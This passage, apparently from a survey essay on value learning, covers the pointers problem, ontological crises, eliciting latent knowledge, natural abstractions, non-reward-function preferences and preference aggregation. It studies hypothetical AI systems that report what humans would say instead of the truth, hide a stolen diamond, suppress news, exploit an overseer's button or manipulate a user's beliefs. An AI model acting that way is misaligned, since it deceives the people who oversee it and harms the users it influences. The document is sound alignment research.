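John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, uses a similar example in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). He starts from the observation that people care about how things are, not about their own estimates. This is hard to reconcile with his second observation, that the things people care about, such as trees, friends and happiness, are latent variables in their world models, which means that people infer them and never observe them directly. Alice, for example, infers a tree or a smile from the light that reaches her eyes.

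To act on her hope, a learner has to find whatever corresponds to "his happiness" in the world or in its own world model. Wentworth calls this the pointers problem. The problem is to determine which functions of which variables, if any, correspond to the latent variables in a person's world model, and how a programmer could turn that correspondence into an objective. The false beliefs and missing features discussed earlier were simpler, because "a locked door" and "a quiet café" at least referred to the same things for Alice and the learner.

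The problem remains even if Alice reasons perfectly. Wentworth points out that a rational person doesn't have to work out everything she values. If her goal adds up the happiness of a million people and a choice affects only one of them, she needs to compare only that one person's happiness under each option. Her behaviour then contains no information about the other 999,999.

### Why ranking pictures of worlds doesn't reveal the goal

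A learner could try to find out what Alice cares about by asking her to rank pictures of possible worlds. In Wentworth's example, one of these worlds contains an unreported genocide in a distant country. Alice would much prefer a world without it, but she can't examine whole worlds, and the pictures probably won't show the killing unless the learner already knows that it matters. In another world, the genocide has reached the news, and Alice ranks that world low after seeing a picture of a broadcast about mass graves.

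The table gives these worlds scores out of 10.

| World | Score Alice gives the pictures | Score she would give if she knew everything |
|---|---|---|
| No genocide | 10 | 10 |
| Genocide that nobody reports | 10 | 0 |
| Genocide in the news | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the learner has one feature for genocide and another for genocide in the news. The first two worlds differ only in the genocide and get the same score, so the weight on genocide must be 0. The third world scores 10 less, so the weight on genocide in the news must be −10. Only these weights fit Alice's scores perfectly. In the earlier example of accuracy and length, the data fitted many goals, but here they fit only the wrong one. A system that pursues this goal gains as much by keeping a genocide out of the news as by preventing it.

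The learner might instead describe actions it could take and ask Alice to rank them. Wentworth gives three reasons why this fails. Alice can't work out all the consequences of a complicated action, and even if she could reason that far, an inaccurate world model might lead her to the wrong ones. Her world model may also lack the concepts needed to understand the action, as a medieval farmer's would have lacked those needed to understand genetic engineering.

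Lang and Forré express the difference between the two columns of scores as two sums that use the same weights:

value of what happened = Σ weight × extent to which the feature is present

feedback = Σ weight × extent to which the person believes the feature is present

The first sum assumes there is a fact about how far each feature is present, even when the person can't determine it. One of their examples is whether a long mathematical proof is correct. The assumption also holds for the genocide, which is either happening or not, but it fails for some things people care about.

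### Variables that correspond to nothing

Wentworth gives the example of someone who wants ghosts to be happy and would not be satisfied with only believing that they are. If ghosts do not exist, a system that tries to satisfy this goal has nothing to act on.

Someone who cares about ghosts and a hundred other things can drop the ghosts and keep the rest, so Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, proposed a harder case. In it, people explain most of their morality, including why they should be honest and shouldn't murder relatives, by what makes the ghosts of their ancestors happy. If they learned there were no ghosts, they would eventually settle on new values, but beforehand they wouldn't trust that reaction to be right. Even a perfect prediction of the reaction wouldn't show whether an AI system should act on it.

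Behaviour also does little to show which goal a person has. People who burn incense for the ghosts may also do it because it is the custom or because they like the smell. All three reasons lead to the same behaviour, but only the last two would still be reasons to burn incense if people discovered that there are no ghosts.

Demski also gives a non-supernatural example, depression. People speak of it as a single condition that causes low mood, poor sleep and tiredness. According to Demski, many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another, with no single cause. Suppose Alice wants her brother to be less depressed, and the learner's world model contains each of these problems and the links between them, but no variable for depression. The learner may be much better than Alice at predicting how he will feel, but it still has to decide which combination of changes would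 count as what she wants, including whether he would be less depressed if he slept well but felt just as low.

If the learner uses Alice's world model, in which her goal is well defined, its predictions will be as poor as hers. Its own model will give better predictions, but her goal may not be defined in it. More accurate programming won't remove this tradeoff, because programmers can improve the learner's model but not Alice's.

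### Moving a goal from one world model to another

Almost ten years before Wentworth's essay, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) described the same difficulty for a single agent that replaces its world model with a better one. A programmer defines the agent's goal in terms of the things in the old model, so the goal may no longer be well defined in the new one. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. In his example, an agent has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its classical physics defines by the movement of atoms. It then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects.

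One way to avoid this problem is to define the goal by what the agent's sensors report, since those reports keep their meaning when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this approach because people care about what happens in the world, and an agent with such a goal might manipulate its sensors instead of changing the world.

His own method translates the goal. A map φ gives, for each state in the new model, the probabilities that it corresponds to each state in the old one. The value of a new state is then the average value of the old states it might correspond to:

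new value of state s = Σ φ(old state | s) × old value of that state

To find φ, de Blanc looks for two maps between the models, one in each direction, that let each model approximate the other's predictions. A state in the new model is translated into the old model, which predicts the result of an action, and that result is translated back. The translated result should be close to the new model's own prediction, and the same should hold in the other direction. The two models should also agree on what the agent will see. A program adjusts both maps to reduce the total error, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, as far as it can.

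De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four cells. It can move left or right and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The table shows the best map the program found in ten runs and the resulting values. The last column applies the same map to a different goal, which is to stand in the third of the four cells.

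| Cell in the new model | Corresponding cell in the old model | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was the third cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal survives, as de Blanc thought it should. The other goal is less clear, because the third of four cells is one step from the right end and two steps from the left, and no cell in the longer corridor is both. The map sends the agent to cell 4, one step from the right end. But if the programmer had chosen the third cell because it was two steps from a door on the left, the agent should go to cell 3. The map can't take the programmer's reason into account because it depends only on how the two models behave.

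The method can also be applied when the old model includes a ghost and the new model does not. Suppose the ghost's mood never changes and never affects anything the agent can sense. The error is smallest when the map treats the ghost as equally likely to be happy or sad in every cell. A goal of having a happy ghost is then worth 0.5 everywhere, so it no longer gives the agent a reason to act. That result is sensible for one idle ghost, but the same method could remove people's reasons for honesty if those reasons depend on their ancestors' ghosts.

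De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It works only for models with a limited number of states, and the calculation becomes impractical when that number is large. It also requires both models to be written out, but a learner that serves Alice has to infer her model.

### Training a system to report what it knows

Large neural networks present the opposite difficulty, because developers can't easily read the networks' own world models. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, ask how to train such a system to report what it knows. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, people judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out a sequence whose video they like. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might let a thief tamper with the camera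 so that it still shows a diamond, and then take the real one. To predict that video correctly, the system must represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations.

The obvious remedy is to add a reporter, a part of the network that reads these calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" Developers would train it on simple situations in which people are sure of the answer, and hope that it answers honestly in complicated ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce:

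- **The direct translator** works out the answer from what the system has inferred about the world. If the system represents what is at every point in space, for example, the translator looks up where the diamond is and checks whether that is inside the vault.
- **The human simulator** works out what a person who saw the actions and the predicted video would say.

The translator and the simulator both answer every training question correctly as long as people do, so the training gives no reason to prefer the translator. If people make mistakes, the training favours the simulator. Suppose people answer questions about 1,000 videos and get ten wrong. A perfect simulator matches all 1,000 answers, while a perfect translator matches only 990. When the camera footage hides the theft, the translator reports it, while the simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

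Christiano and colleagues tried to change the training so that it would favour the translator. For each change, they then looked for a counterexample.

| Change to the training | Why it should favour the translator | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Someone tampers with the vault on purpose and supplies the correct answers | An ordinary observer would miss some of the tricks | The reporter simulates a more thorough observer, who checks for every trick that people know |
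| AI assistants teach people more science first | People can then recognise more of the tricks | The system may still learn things faster than people can |
| People adopt whichever world model predicts best | They would know what the system knows | That model may have no variable for the diamond, so they can't answer the question |
| Penalise complicated reporters | A simulator needs a whole human world model | Translating from a much larger world model may be more complicated still |
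| Penalise slow reporters | A translator can reuse the system's calculations | Simulating a person may be quick enough on the training questions |

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* also discuss a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the system's internal state. The counterexample is a simulator that uses the internal state as a source of randomness to pick one of the situations that would fit the video, then describes that situation. Its answers vary more with the internal state without being any more honest.

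These arguments concern the worst case. Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can think of one plausible situation in which it would fail. They say it isn't obvious which reporter ordinary training would produce. They consider the last counterexample in the table the weakest, since a cleverly chosen set of questions might make honest translation the quickest way to answer. But the example still shows that high accuracy on questions people can answer is no evidence that a reporter is a translator.

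### Learning the person's beliefs as well as the goal

Demski replied to Wentworth that nobody should impose a way of matching the two world models from outside, because the person has preferences about how to deal with a mismatch. If a learner has Alice's goal exactly right but has become convinced that the moon is made of blue cheese, it will make plans that she has good reason to distrust. Demski concludes that the learner should acquire both her goal and her prior, the beliefs from which she would start interpreting evidence. He argues that this loses nothing, because if Alice would trust the learner's scientific methods, a learner that starts from her prior will come to trust them too.

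People's actual beliefs are often poor, so Demski means the prior they would endorse on reflection. This gives a reasonable answer to the question about depression. Alice can believe that an experienced psychiatrist judges her brother's condition better than she does, even if the psychiatrist thinks about depression quite differently. A learner should likewise aim for estimates that she would regard as better than her own. If it aimed instead for estimates that agree with hers, it could succeed by misleading her.

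The proposal makes the task larger, because the learner now has to infer Alice's goal, her beliefs and her standards for improving those beliefs from the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that her behaviour can't establish what she would be right to endorse. Programmers would have to supply a normative assumption about what counts as reflection. Their choice could affect the result, because a person who gives up her belief in ghosts might reach different values after a week of argument than after a year of mourning.

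Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of learning agents, suggests that the paradox comes from treating the person's world model as fixed. People learn, so their world model is better described as a prior over many possible worlds. She proposes defining the goal on a basic model that leaves a lot unspecified. Each hypothesis in the prior fills in the details and includes a map back to the basic model, so the goal has a value under every hypothesis before anyone knows which one is true.

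Calculating that value works as in de Blanc's method, except that the maps exist from the start. If the agent's basic model had been "a corridor of unknown length with a right end", finding a fifth cell would not have caused a crisis. De Blanc suggested that programmers could translate a goal to a family of models before switching the agent on.

Kosoy argues that a learner that shares Alice's prior can do better than Alice, even if she already acts well on that prior, because the learner can observe and do things that she can't, such as run a large computer. Kosoy leaves open the harder question of what to do about hypotheses that predict the same observations. If Alice's basic model treats depression as a single quantity, then every hypothesis needs a map that gives her brother's level of depression, even if the hypothesis contains only separate symptoms. One map might give most weight to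 sleep and another to mood, and no observation would show which is right.

### Whether understanding the words is enough

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, questions whether a very capable system would have this problem. He argues that it would know what people mean by their words, and also what wiser people with more coherent concepts would want those words to refer to. He compares the system to an alien who talks with someone about happiness until they both mean the same thing by it, but who still doesn't care whether people are happy. Ngo thinks the remaining problem is one of motivation, which is different from the problem of a child who believes in ghosts.

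Wentworth agreed that a system may well have variables that match what people mean, but replied that developers still have to identify those variables to train the system on them. Suppose they train a system to maximise how often someone presses a button, and that person promises to press it in return for the design of a fusion power generator. The system may represent exactly what the person wants, but a design will still meet the system's goal if the person won't notice its harmful side effects until after pressing the button.

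Christiano and colleagues require a convincing counterexample to involve a system that understands the question, so the simulator in the vault example hasn't misunderstood the word "diamond". It may know that the diamond is gone and what people mean by asking, but its training rewards it for the answer people would give. This supports Ngo's view that understanding isn't the main obstacle in such cases, and also Wentworth's view that understanding doesn't solve the problem, because the training signal refers to people's answers and not to the diamond.

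Chatbots now follow most everyday requests without anyone defining the words, which is evidence for Ngo's premise for words with a settled use. The premise is less secure when people haven't agreed what a word should cover. For example, a system could know everything people have ever said about depression and still find no agreed answer to whether Alice's brother is better.

### Whether different learners arrive at the same concepts

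The pointers problem would be much easier if people and AI systems independently formed the same concepts. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) divides this idea into three claims. The first is that most physical systems can be summarised briefly without losing any information that matters far away from them. A gear has an enormous number of atoms, but its angle of rotation is enough to predict the rest of the gearbox. The second claim is that these summaries are the concepts people normally use. The third is that a wide variety of learners will find roughly the same summaries.

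For some concepts, this can be proved under stated conditions. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two agents who make the same predictions about two sets of observations but may explain them with different latent variables. Each agent's variable must account for the whole connection between the two sets, so that once its value is known, one set provides no further information about the other.

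Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random. One lands heads 75% of the time and the other 25%. Alice and the learner observe two flips of the chosen coin, and Alice cares which coin it is. The learner's world model has no variable for the coin. It stores only the first flip and predicts that the second will match it 62.5% of the time. It gives each pair of results the same probability as Alice's model does, so no number of such pairs could show that either model is wrong. But the first flip identifies the coin correctly only 75% of the time, so the learner can't reliably act on Alice's goal.

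If each set instead contains 100 flips, a learner that remembers only the first 100 can tell which coin it was by checking whether most of them were heads, and will be wrong less than one time in a million. Wentworth and Lorell prove more generally that Alice can be certain her variable is a function of the learner's, whatever variable the learner uses, if and only if each set of observations is enough by itself to determine her variable. They also prove a version for cases like the coin flips, in which each set determines the variable almost perfectly.

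Temperature meets the condition approximately, because the temperature of a gas at equilibrium can be estimated from any large part of it. Trees probably come close, since there are many of them and each provides evidence about the others. The happiness of Alice's missing friend is a harder case, because a smile may hide misery and his state of mind may leave few traces that anyone could check against each other. Wentworth and Lorell also note that a variable of this kind doesn't always exist. Where it doesn't, the learner's concepts may still match Alice's, but the theorem can't guarantee it. Even where the theorem applies, it shows only that some function connects her variable to the learner's, and someone would still have to find that function.

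Wentworth and Lorell think the evidence shows that concepts largely match in practice. They point out that babies learn new words from a few examples, so babies must already have singled out most of the things a word might refer to. Neural networks also appear to contain representations of many concepts that people recognise. Researchers can merge different networks or graft parts of one onto another, and a 2024 study by Huh and colleagues suggests that different networks largely converge on common representations.

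Of the findings about neural networks, only the one about recognisable concepts compares networks with people. It suggests that networks represent some human concepts, but doesn't show how closely the boundaries of those concepts match or how many other concepts have no counterpart. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues could recognise some of the structure inside large language models, but also found a lot that they couldn't. Networks may also agree with one another because developers train them on text and photographs that people made. They may converge on people's way of describing the world even if there are other efficient ways to describe it. Systems that learn mostly from scientific instruments or their own experiments would be a better test.

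A commenter on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* made a related objection, that a concept can be useful without being the only useful one. Competing schools of science often describe the same phenomenon successfully in different terms. The essay proposed to settle the question by calculating which summaries carry information across realistic simulations, then checking whether people recognise them and whether different networks learn them. *Natural Abstractions*, a detailed 2023 review of this research programme, criticised its progress, methods and relevance to AI safety.

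If a network's concepts matched Alice's, several repairs would be easier. She could state her goal in words, and developers could look for the variables that correspond to those words. Lang and Forré note that their proposed translation from a model's internal features to a person's resembles existing work with sparse autoencoders, tools that convert a language model's internal activity into features people can interpret.

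But matching concepts would not show that the learner had the right goal. The learner that ranked worlds by their pictures had accurate concepts of both genocide and news of genocide, and it still gave all the weight to the news. A learner that shares people's concepts also has their concepts of approval, belief and appearance. When people judge by appearances, those concepts will often fit their judgements best.

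## Whether a person's goals have the form of a reward function

The discussion of errors so far has assumed that Alice has a true reward function, which the learner may or may not find. If her goals don't have that form, the fitting procedure will still return the best-scoring candidate, but no candidate can be right. For a right answer to exist, Alice has to be able to compare any two options, and her preferences can't depend on how someone asks about them. Her goal also has to break down into scores for single steps and stay the same while the learner watches. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people often don't meet these conditions, and that most work on making AI systems follow human values assumes they do.

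### Choices where neither option is better

A reward function gives every option a number, so for any two options, either one is better or they are equally good. In the workshop draft *Aligning AI with Human Values* (2025), the philosopher Ruth Chang argues that two options can also be "on a par", meaning that they are very different but in the same general range of value. Suppose Alice tastes a jasmine tea and a rooibos and finds neither better. Someone then brings her a slightly nicer jasmine. If the first two teas had been exactly equal, the nicer jasmine would have to be better than the rooibos, because any advantage breaks a tie. But Alice may prefer the new jasmine to the old one and still find that neither it nor the rooibos is better, and no three numbers fit all of these judgements.

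The tea example is meant to rule out the reply that Alice lacks information, because she is the authority on how the teas taste to her now. Another reply is that "better" is vague. Chang answers that people can settle a vague case by arbitrarily choosing a sharper definition, but nobody should decide that way whether a child goes into foster care. A sceptic could still say that one tea is better but Alice can't tell, because small differences are harder to taste between different teas than between similar ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments from 2019 and 2023 as evidence that some people's preferences are incomplete.

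Suppose Alice picks the nicer jasmine over the ordinary one 95% of the time, but picks each of them over the rooibos half the time. If the record contains equal numbers of each comparison and β is 1, the best-fitting rewards are about 0.66 for the nicer jasmine, 0 for the rooibos and −0.66 for the ordinary jasmine. They predict that Alice will choose the nicer jasmine over the rooibos 66% of the time, and the rooibos over the ordinary jasmine equally often. A system that maximises these rewards will always make both of those choices for her, although she has neither preference.

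This does no harm when the choice is about tea, but it could when more is at stake. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who can either stay in a democracy and risk severe poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. A system that has fitted numbers to her hesitant answers might steer her towards one country before she has formed a preference.

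A learner can avoid inventing preferences by scoring each quality separately. Suppose the ordinary jasmine scores 6 for fragrance and 3 for body, the rooibos scores 3 and 6, and the nicer jasmine scores 7 and 3. If the learner infers a preference only when one tea is at least as good on both scores and better on one, it reproduces all of Alice's judgements. But this rule leaves every trade-off undecided, including many that Alice would find easy.

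Chang proposes that systems should identify hard choices and leave them to people. If a hiring program finds that one candidate is more productive and another more creative, and that they are on a par overall, it should refer the choice to the hiring committee. If the committee commits to productivity, the program gives productivity slightly more weight from then on. Chang thinks predicting the committee's decision is no substitute for letting it decide, because a commitment can give an option value it didn't have before. If that is right, a learner that studied Alice's life as a philosopher might find a strong preference for philosophy that didn't exist when she chose it over computer science.

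### Preferences that depend on the question

In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, and 72% chose it over a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. Another group chose between the same two programmes but read that 400 people would die under the first, and only 22% chose it.

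A learner that describes the programmes only by their results would treat both groups as facing the same choice. About 47% of all participants chose the first programme, so the learner would infer that people are almost indifferent, which was true of neither group. It could instead treat the effect of the wording as a bias that distorts a fixed preference, but it would need a normative assumption about which wording reveals the real preference.

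Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude instead that people construct many of their preferences when they have to choose. They suggest modelling a decision in three stages. A person judges the options by several concepts, such as health or kindness, then weighs these judgements against each other as far as possible, and acts. On this account, the stable part of Alice is the set of concepts she judges by. A learner that models only her final choices has no information about why she made them, so it can't infer which reasons would still apply to an option she has never seen.

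Inconsistent choices are not the most serious problem with utility functions, according to Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*. A utility function, the economist's counterpart of a reward function, ranks options without recording anything about what goes on inside the person. Sotala argues that this makes it a poor definition of human values for several reasons:

- **People have desires about their desires.** A drug addict can want the drug and also want not to want it. In a test for young children, the child points at a tray with five treats or a tray with two, and receives the treats on the other tray. Three-year-olds often point at the five, even though they understand the rule. A learner that went by the results would infer that they prefer fewer treats.
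- **Wanting differs from liking.** The two depend on distinct processes in the brain, and an intervention can suppress one without affecting the other. Sotala thinks that what people both want and like should count for more than what they only want.
- **Values have to extend to new situations.** American law once held that landowners controlled the air above their land without limit. After the invention of the aeroplane, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. Nobody could have worked out that this was a sensible change from the bare preference for unlimited ownership, without knowing the reasons behind it.

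Sotala instead defines human values as concepts that people associate with good or bad feelings because similar situations rewarded or hurt them in the past. A learner would first find out what a person finds rewarding, then map the person's concepts and the feelings attached to them. This would give it more to reason from than a ranking does. But Sotala acknowledges that the theory is not yet specific enough to make new predictions and doesn't fully explain why people act against their own higher-order desires. The map may also contain contradictions, and the learner would still have to predict how the person would resolve them.

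### Goals that depend on what came before

Even someone with complete and consistent preferences may have a goal that the usual kind of reward function cannot express. Most of this field uses Markov reward functions, in which the reward for a step depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some tasks have no Markov reward function. In their simplest example, an agent on a grid has to keep moving in the same direction, and any of the four directions will do. If the state is only the agent's position, no Markov reward function makes these four policies better than all the others.

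For a smaller example, suppose Alice wants fish at one meal a day and meat at the other, in either order. The learner's states are "lunch" and "dinner", so it has to find four rewards, one for each food at each meal. Each good day (fish then meat, or meat then fish) must earn more than each bad day (fish twice, or meat twice). But the two good days together contain the same four meals as the two bad days: fish at lunch, meat at lunch, fish at dinner and meat at dinner. Both pairs of days therefore have the same total reward, so no choice of the four rewards can make each good day earn more than each bad day.

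If Alice has fish at lunch on half of the days, the fitted rewards will represent her as indifferent at both meals. A system that orders for her on that basis might choose at random, which would give her the same food twice on half of the days. It might also give her fish twice every day, since this earns as much reward as any other choice.

The remedy in this case is to make what Alice had for lunch part of the state at dinner. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points out that the limits found by Abel and colleagues apply to rewards that use the same states as the environment. But adding past events to the state soon makes the number of states unmanageable, because a goal such as keeping a promise may depend on something Alice said years ago.

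A learner could instead score whole histories and so represent any such goal, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that this makes the goal harder to identify. A function that gives 1 to exactly what someone did and 0 to everything else would fit the behaviour perfectly, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy pair.

Abel and colleagues also proved that a computer can efficiently check whether a task has a Markov reward function in a given environment, and construct one if it does. They ran this check on random tasks, each defined as a set of acceptable policies, in small environments that usually had four states and three actions. Many tasks had a suitable reward function, but in nearly all settings some did not. Tasks were less likely to have one when their acceptable policies differed more from one another. Random tasks may be unlike human goals, so these results don't show how often people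 have goals that a Markov reward function can express.

They also prove that a task can have a reward function in each of two environments without having one that works in both, which matters for a system that takes Alice's goal to a new city. Within a single environment, using several rewards at once helps. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several rewards together can characterise any set of deterministic policies, meaning policies that always take the same action in the same state. For Alice, one reward could count fish meals and another meat meals, with the requirement that she gets at least one of each.

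### Goals that change, and systems that change them

When a learner multiplies together the probabilities of Alice's choices, their order doesn't affect the result. From nine fast-food lunches and three bakery lunches, it infers the same preference for fast food whether she mixed them or ate all the fast food first. In the second case she may have changed her mind, and a system that kept ordering fast food would then be serving a goal she has given up.

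A learner can allow for changing goals by giving more weight to recent choices, but it isn't clear that the latest goal should always count most. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe a woman with health problems who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Even if the assistant infers both preferences correctly, it still has to decide which to follow.

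The problem is harder when the system can affect what people want. Carroll and colleagues extend the usual model by giving the person a changeable mental state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state has its own reward function. In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which he will come to believe. He rates being shown them at −100 before he believes them and at 100 afterwards, while being shown nothing is worth 0. Over ten rounds, showing him the theories scores −100 in the first round and 100 in each of the other nine, for a total of 800. A system that maximises the sum of his ratings as he gives them will therefore convert him, even though he would have objected at the start.

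The mathematics doesn't show that this influence is wrong. Carroll and colleagues note that the same numbers can also describe a case where the influence looks desirable, such as a student who hates the first music lesson but loves every later one. They compared eight ways of deciding whose judgement a system should follow and found a serious problem with each.

| Whose judgement counts | Main problem |
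|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The system gains by making people easier to satisfy |
| The person's at the end | Earlier objections to being influenced count for nothing |
| The person's at the start | The system may hold people to goals they have outgrown |
| The person's as it would have developed without the system | The system can't help people develop better goals than they would have reached alone |
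| The person's at each moment, provided that the system doesn't alter how it develops | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| The person's now, ignoring later effects | The system may use clickbait, which pays off at once |
| That of one version of the person, chosen by the designers | The designers have to justify their choice |
| Every version's, each of which must be at least as satisfied as without the system | Doing nothing may be the only policy that qualifies |

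Following someone's initial goal can turn them into a person who rejects it. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, but would dislike being one. A system that follows his initial goal will encourage him to become a poet and then keep him in that life even though he is unhappy.

Carroll and colleagues suspect that there is no definitive answer to which version of a changing person counts, but they are cautiously optimistic, since friends usually manage to help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of this. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that the difficulty also exists at a single moment, because people have preferences at several levels, from passing wishes to long-term commitments, and interacting with a system helps to form them. If success means satisfying the preferences people express, a system that respects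 those preferences can't be told apart from one that has shaped them.

### One reward function for many people

Developers usually train a chatbot's reward model on comparisons from many annotators, without identifying who made each one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this a case of hidden context, meaning any information that affects people's judgements but isn't given to the reward model. Hidden context can also arise in data from one person, because it can include the annotator's mood or the day of the week.

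Suppose ten annotators compare three answers, A, B and C. Six rank them A, B, C from best to worst, and the other four rank them B, C, A. Nobody hesitates or makes mistakes. A majority of six prefers A to both B and C, and all ten prefer B to C.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that if every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared, the fitted scores rank the answers by Borda count. Borda count is a voting rule in which each person gives an answer one point for every answer they rank below it.

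| Answer | Points from the six | Points from the four | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 × 2 = 12 | 4 × 0 = 0 | 12 |
| B | 6 × 1 = 6 | 4 × 2 = 8 | 14 |
| C | 6 × 0 = 0 | 4 × 1 = 4 | 4 |

With unlimited comparisons, the Bradley–Terry rule scores A at 0, B at about 0.31 and C at about −1.24, so B ranks first even though most people prefer A. These scores predict that people will choose B over A 58% of the time, but only 40% of them do. Each of the ten people chooses consistently, but the model treats a disagreement between two groups as one person's inconsistency.

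Choosing B may be reasonable, because it is nobody's last choice, while A is the last choice of four people. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues more generally that any method of learning from preferences contains a rule for collective decisions, whether or not the developers meant to choose one. In this example, the result also depends on details unrelated to what people want. Without C among the answers, A would have won by six to four. A would also come first if annotators compared A with B more than twice as often as they compared each of the other pairs. The six who prefer A could also make it win by falsely claiming to like B least, which would change the counts to 12 for A, 8 for B and 10 for C.

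Comparisons also leave out how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for students from poorer families. Suppose the information is worth −1 to the 80% who don't need it and 10 to the 20% who do. Its average value is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = 1.2, so including it does more good than harm. But 80% of the comparisons favour the answer without it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

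Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average value from comparisons alone when there is hidden context. The fitted reward function still ranks the options correctly if the hidden part of people's judgements varies independently and in the same way for every option. Passing moods may roughly meet this condition, but the grant doesn't, because it matters a great deal to some users and hardly at all to others.

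Their own method estimates a range of values for each answer instead of a single score. They tested it on a public dataset in which annotators chose the more helpful answer in some comparisons and the less harmful one in others. The text of the answers explained 89% of the estimated variation in value for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the researchers mixed the two. The method therefore detected that something was missing, even though it had no information about which criterion each annotator had used.

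They also used prompts written to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of these prompts. When the researchers instead scored each answer near the bottom of its estimated range, one version of their method reduced this to 13%. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model. This caution suits the task of avoiding harmful answers, but it would not help the students who need the grant, because the low value for everyone else would count against mentioning it.

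### Following norms instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences are the wrong target for a system that people use for many purposes. They propose that each system follow standards suited to its role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that the people it affects negotiate these standards. An assistant following such a standard could handle the woman's request for fast food without working out which of her preferences is the real one. People might agree, for instance, that an assistant should remind her once of her earlier instruction and then do as she asks.

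This proposal also changes what the training data mean. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) agrees that an annotator who picks the better of two answers is mostly judging which one meets a standard for that kind of answer, rather than reporting what the eventual user wants. It adds that current methods don't update their data after developers collect them, so a deployed model keeps following old data while its users and the world change. Norms also change, so making them the target doesn't remove this problem.

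*Positive Alignment* (2026) accepts that standards for a role may sometimes override preferences. *Position* (2026) also rejects preferences as the target, but objects to relying on negotiation, because a fair procedure may endorse values that harm others if the parties hold those values. *Position* argues instead for a set of non-negotiable minimum requirements, and admits that these would rule out many preferences people have. People also disagree about who should write the requirements.

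An assistant that follows norms still has to infer people's goals from their behaviour. If it orders coffee for Alice in Lisbon, it has to work out whether she goes to the bakery for the quiet or the price. It can use the standards for its role to decide when to ask her and when to leave a decision to her, but it can't learn her reasons from them.

### A reward function as an approximation

Defenders of reward functions can argue that one might be a useful approximation of a person's goals even if people don't have one in their heads. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept part of this defence. They describe utility functions as "at best, *approximate* representations of human preferences", but value them for being compact, since a complete list of someone's comparisons between options would be enormous and would give no guidance in new situations. They also accept that learning a reward function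 is appropriate for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other. Drivers choosing a route, for example, routinely weigh saving a few minutes against paying a toll.

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticises developers for using preferences in place of values, and points out that newer training methods without a reward model still learn from the same kind of preference data. It cites Marcus Arvan's 2024 claim that the idea of solving alignment is a fantasy based on philosophical misunderstandings. The success of route planning is evidence against Arvan's claim, at least for narrow tasks.

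The defence does make it harder to judge how good a fit is. The STARC distance measures how far the inferred reward function is from the true one, and Hong and colleagues' theorem limits a similar error. If Alice has no true reward function, there is nothing to measure the distance to. Developers would have to test the approximation by its results, for instance by asking her whether she accepts its trade-offs in the situations where the system will use it. Her answers may depend on how the questions are worded, but a narrow task involves few enough trade-offs that developers can ask about each one in several ways.

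Each failure described here becomes more likely as a system's task grows. Someone ordering lunch rarely faces an important choice between options that are on a par, and her tastes won't change much before the food arrives. Over a career, she will face many such choices, and the system's advice may help to shape the preferences she later uses to judge that advice. A reward function fitted to what Alice does in the mornings may be good enough for ordering her coffee in Lisbon, but it would be a poor basis for advising her on whether to move there.

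## What a system does with a wrongly inferred goal

A fitted model can represent Alice as wanting low prices when she actually wants quiet, and still predict her mornings for years. The error starts to matter when a system uses the model to choose for her. Predicting what Alice will do requires accurate scores only for the places she is likely to visit, but a system choosing for her compares all the places it can find and takes the one with the highest score. A café can get the highest score because it is good or because the learner's estimate of it is much too high.

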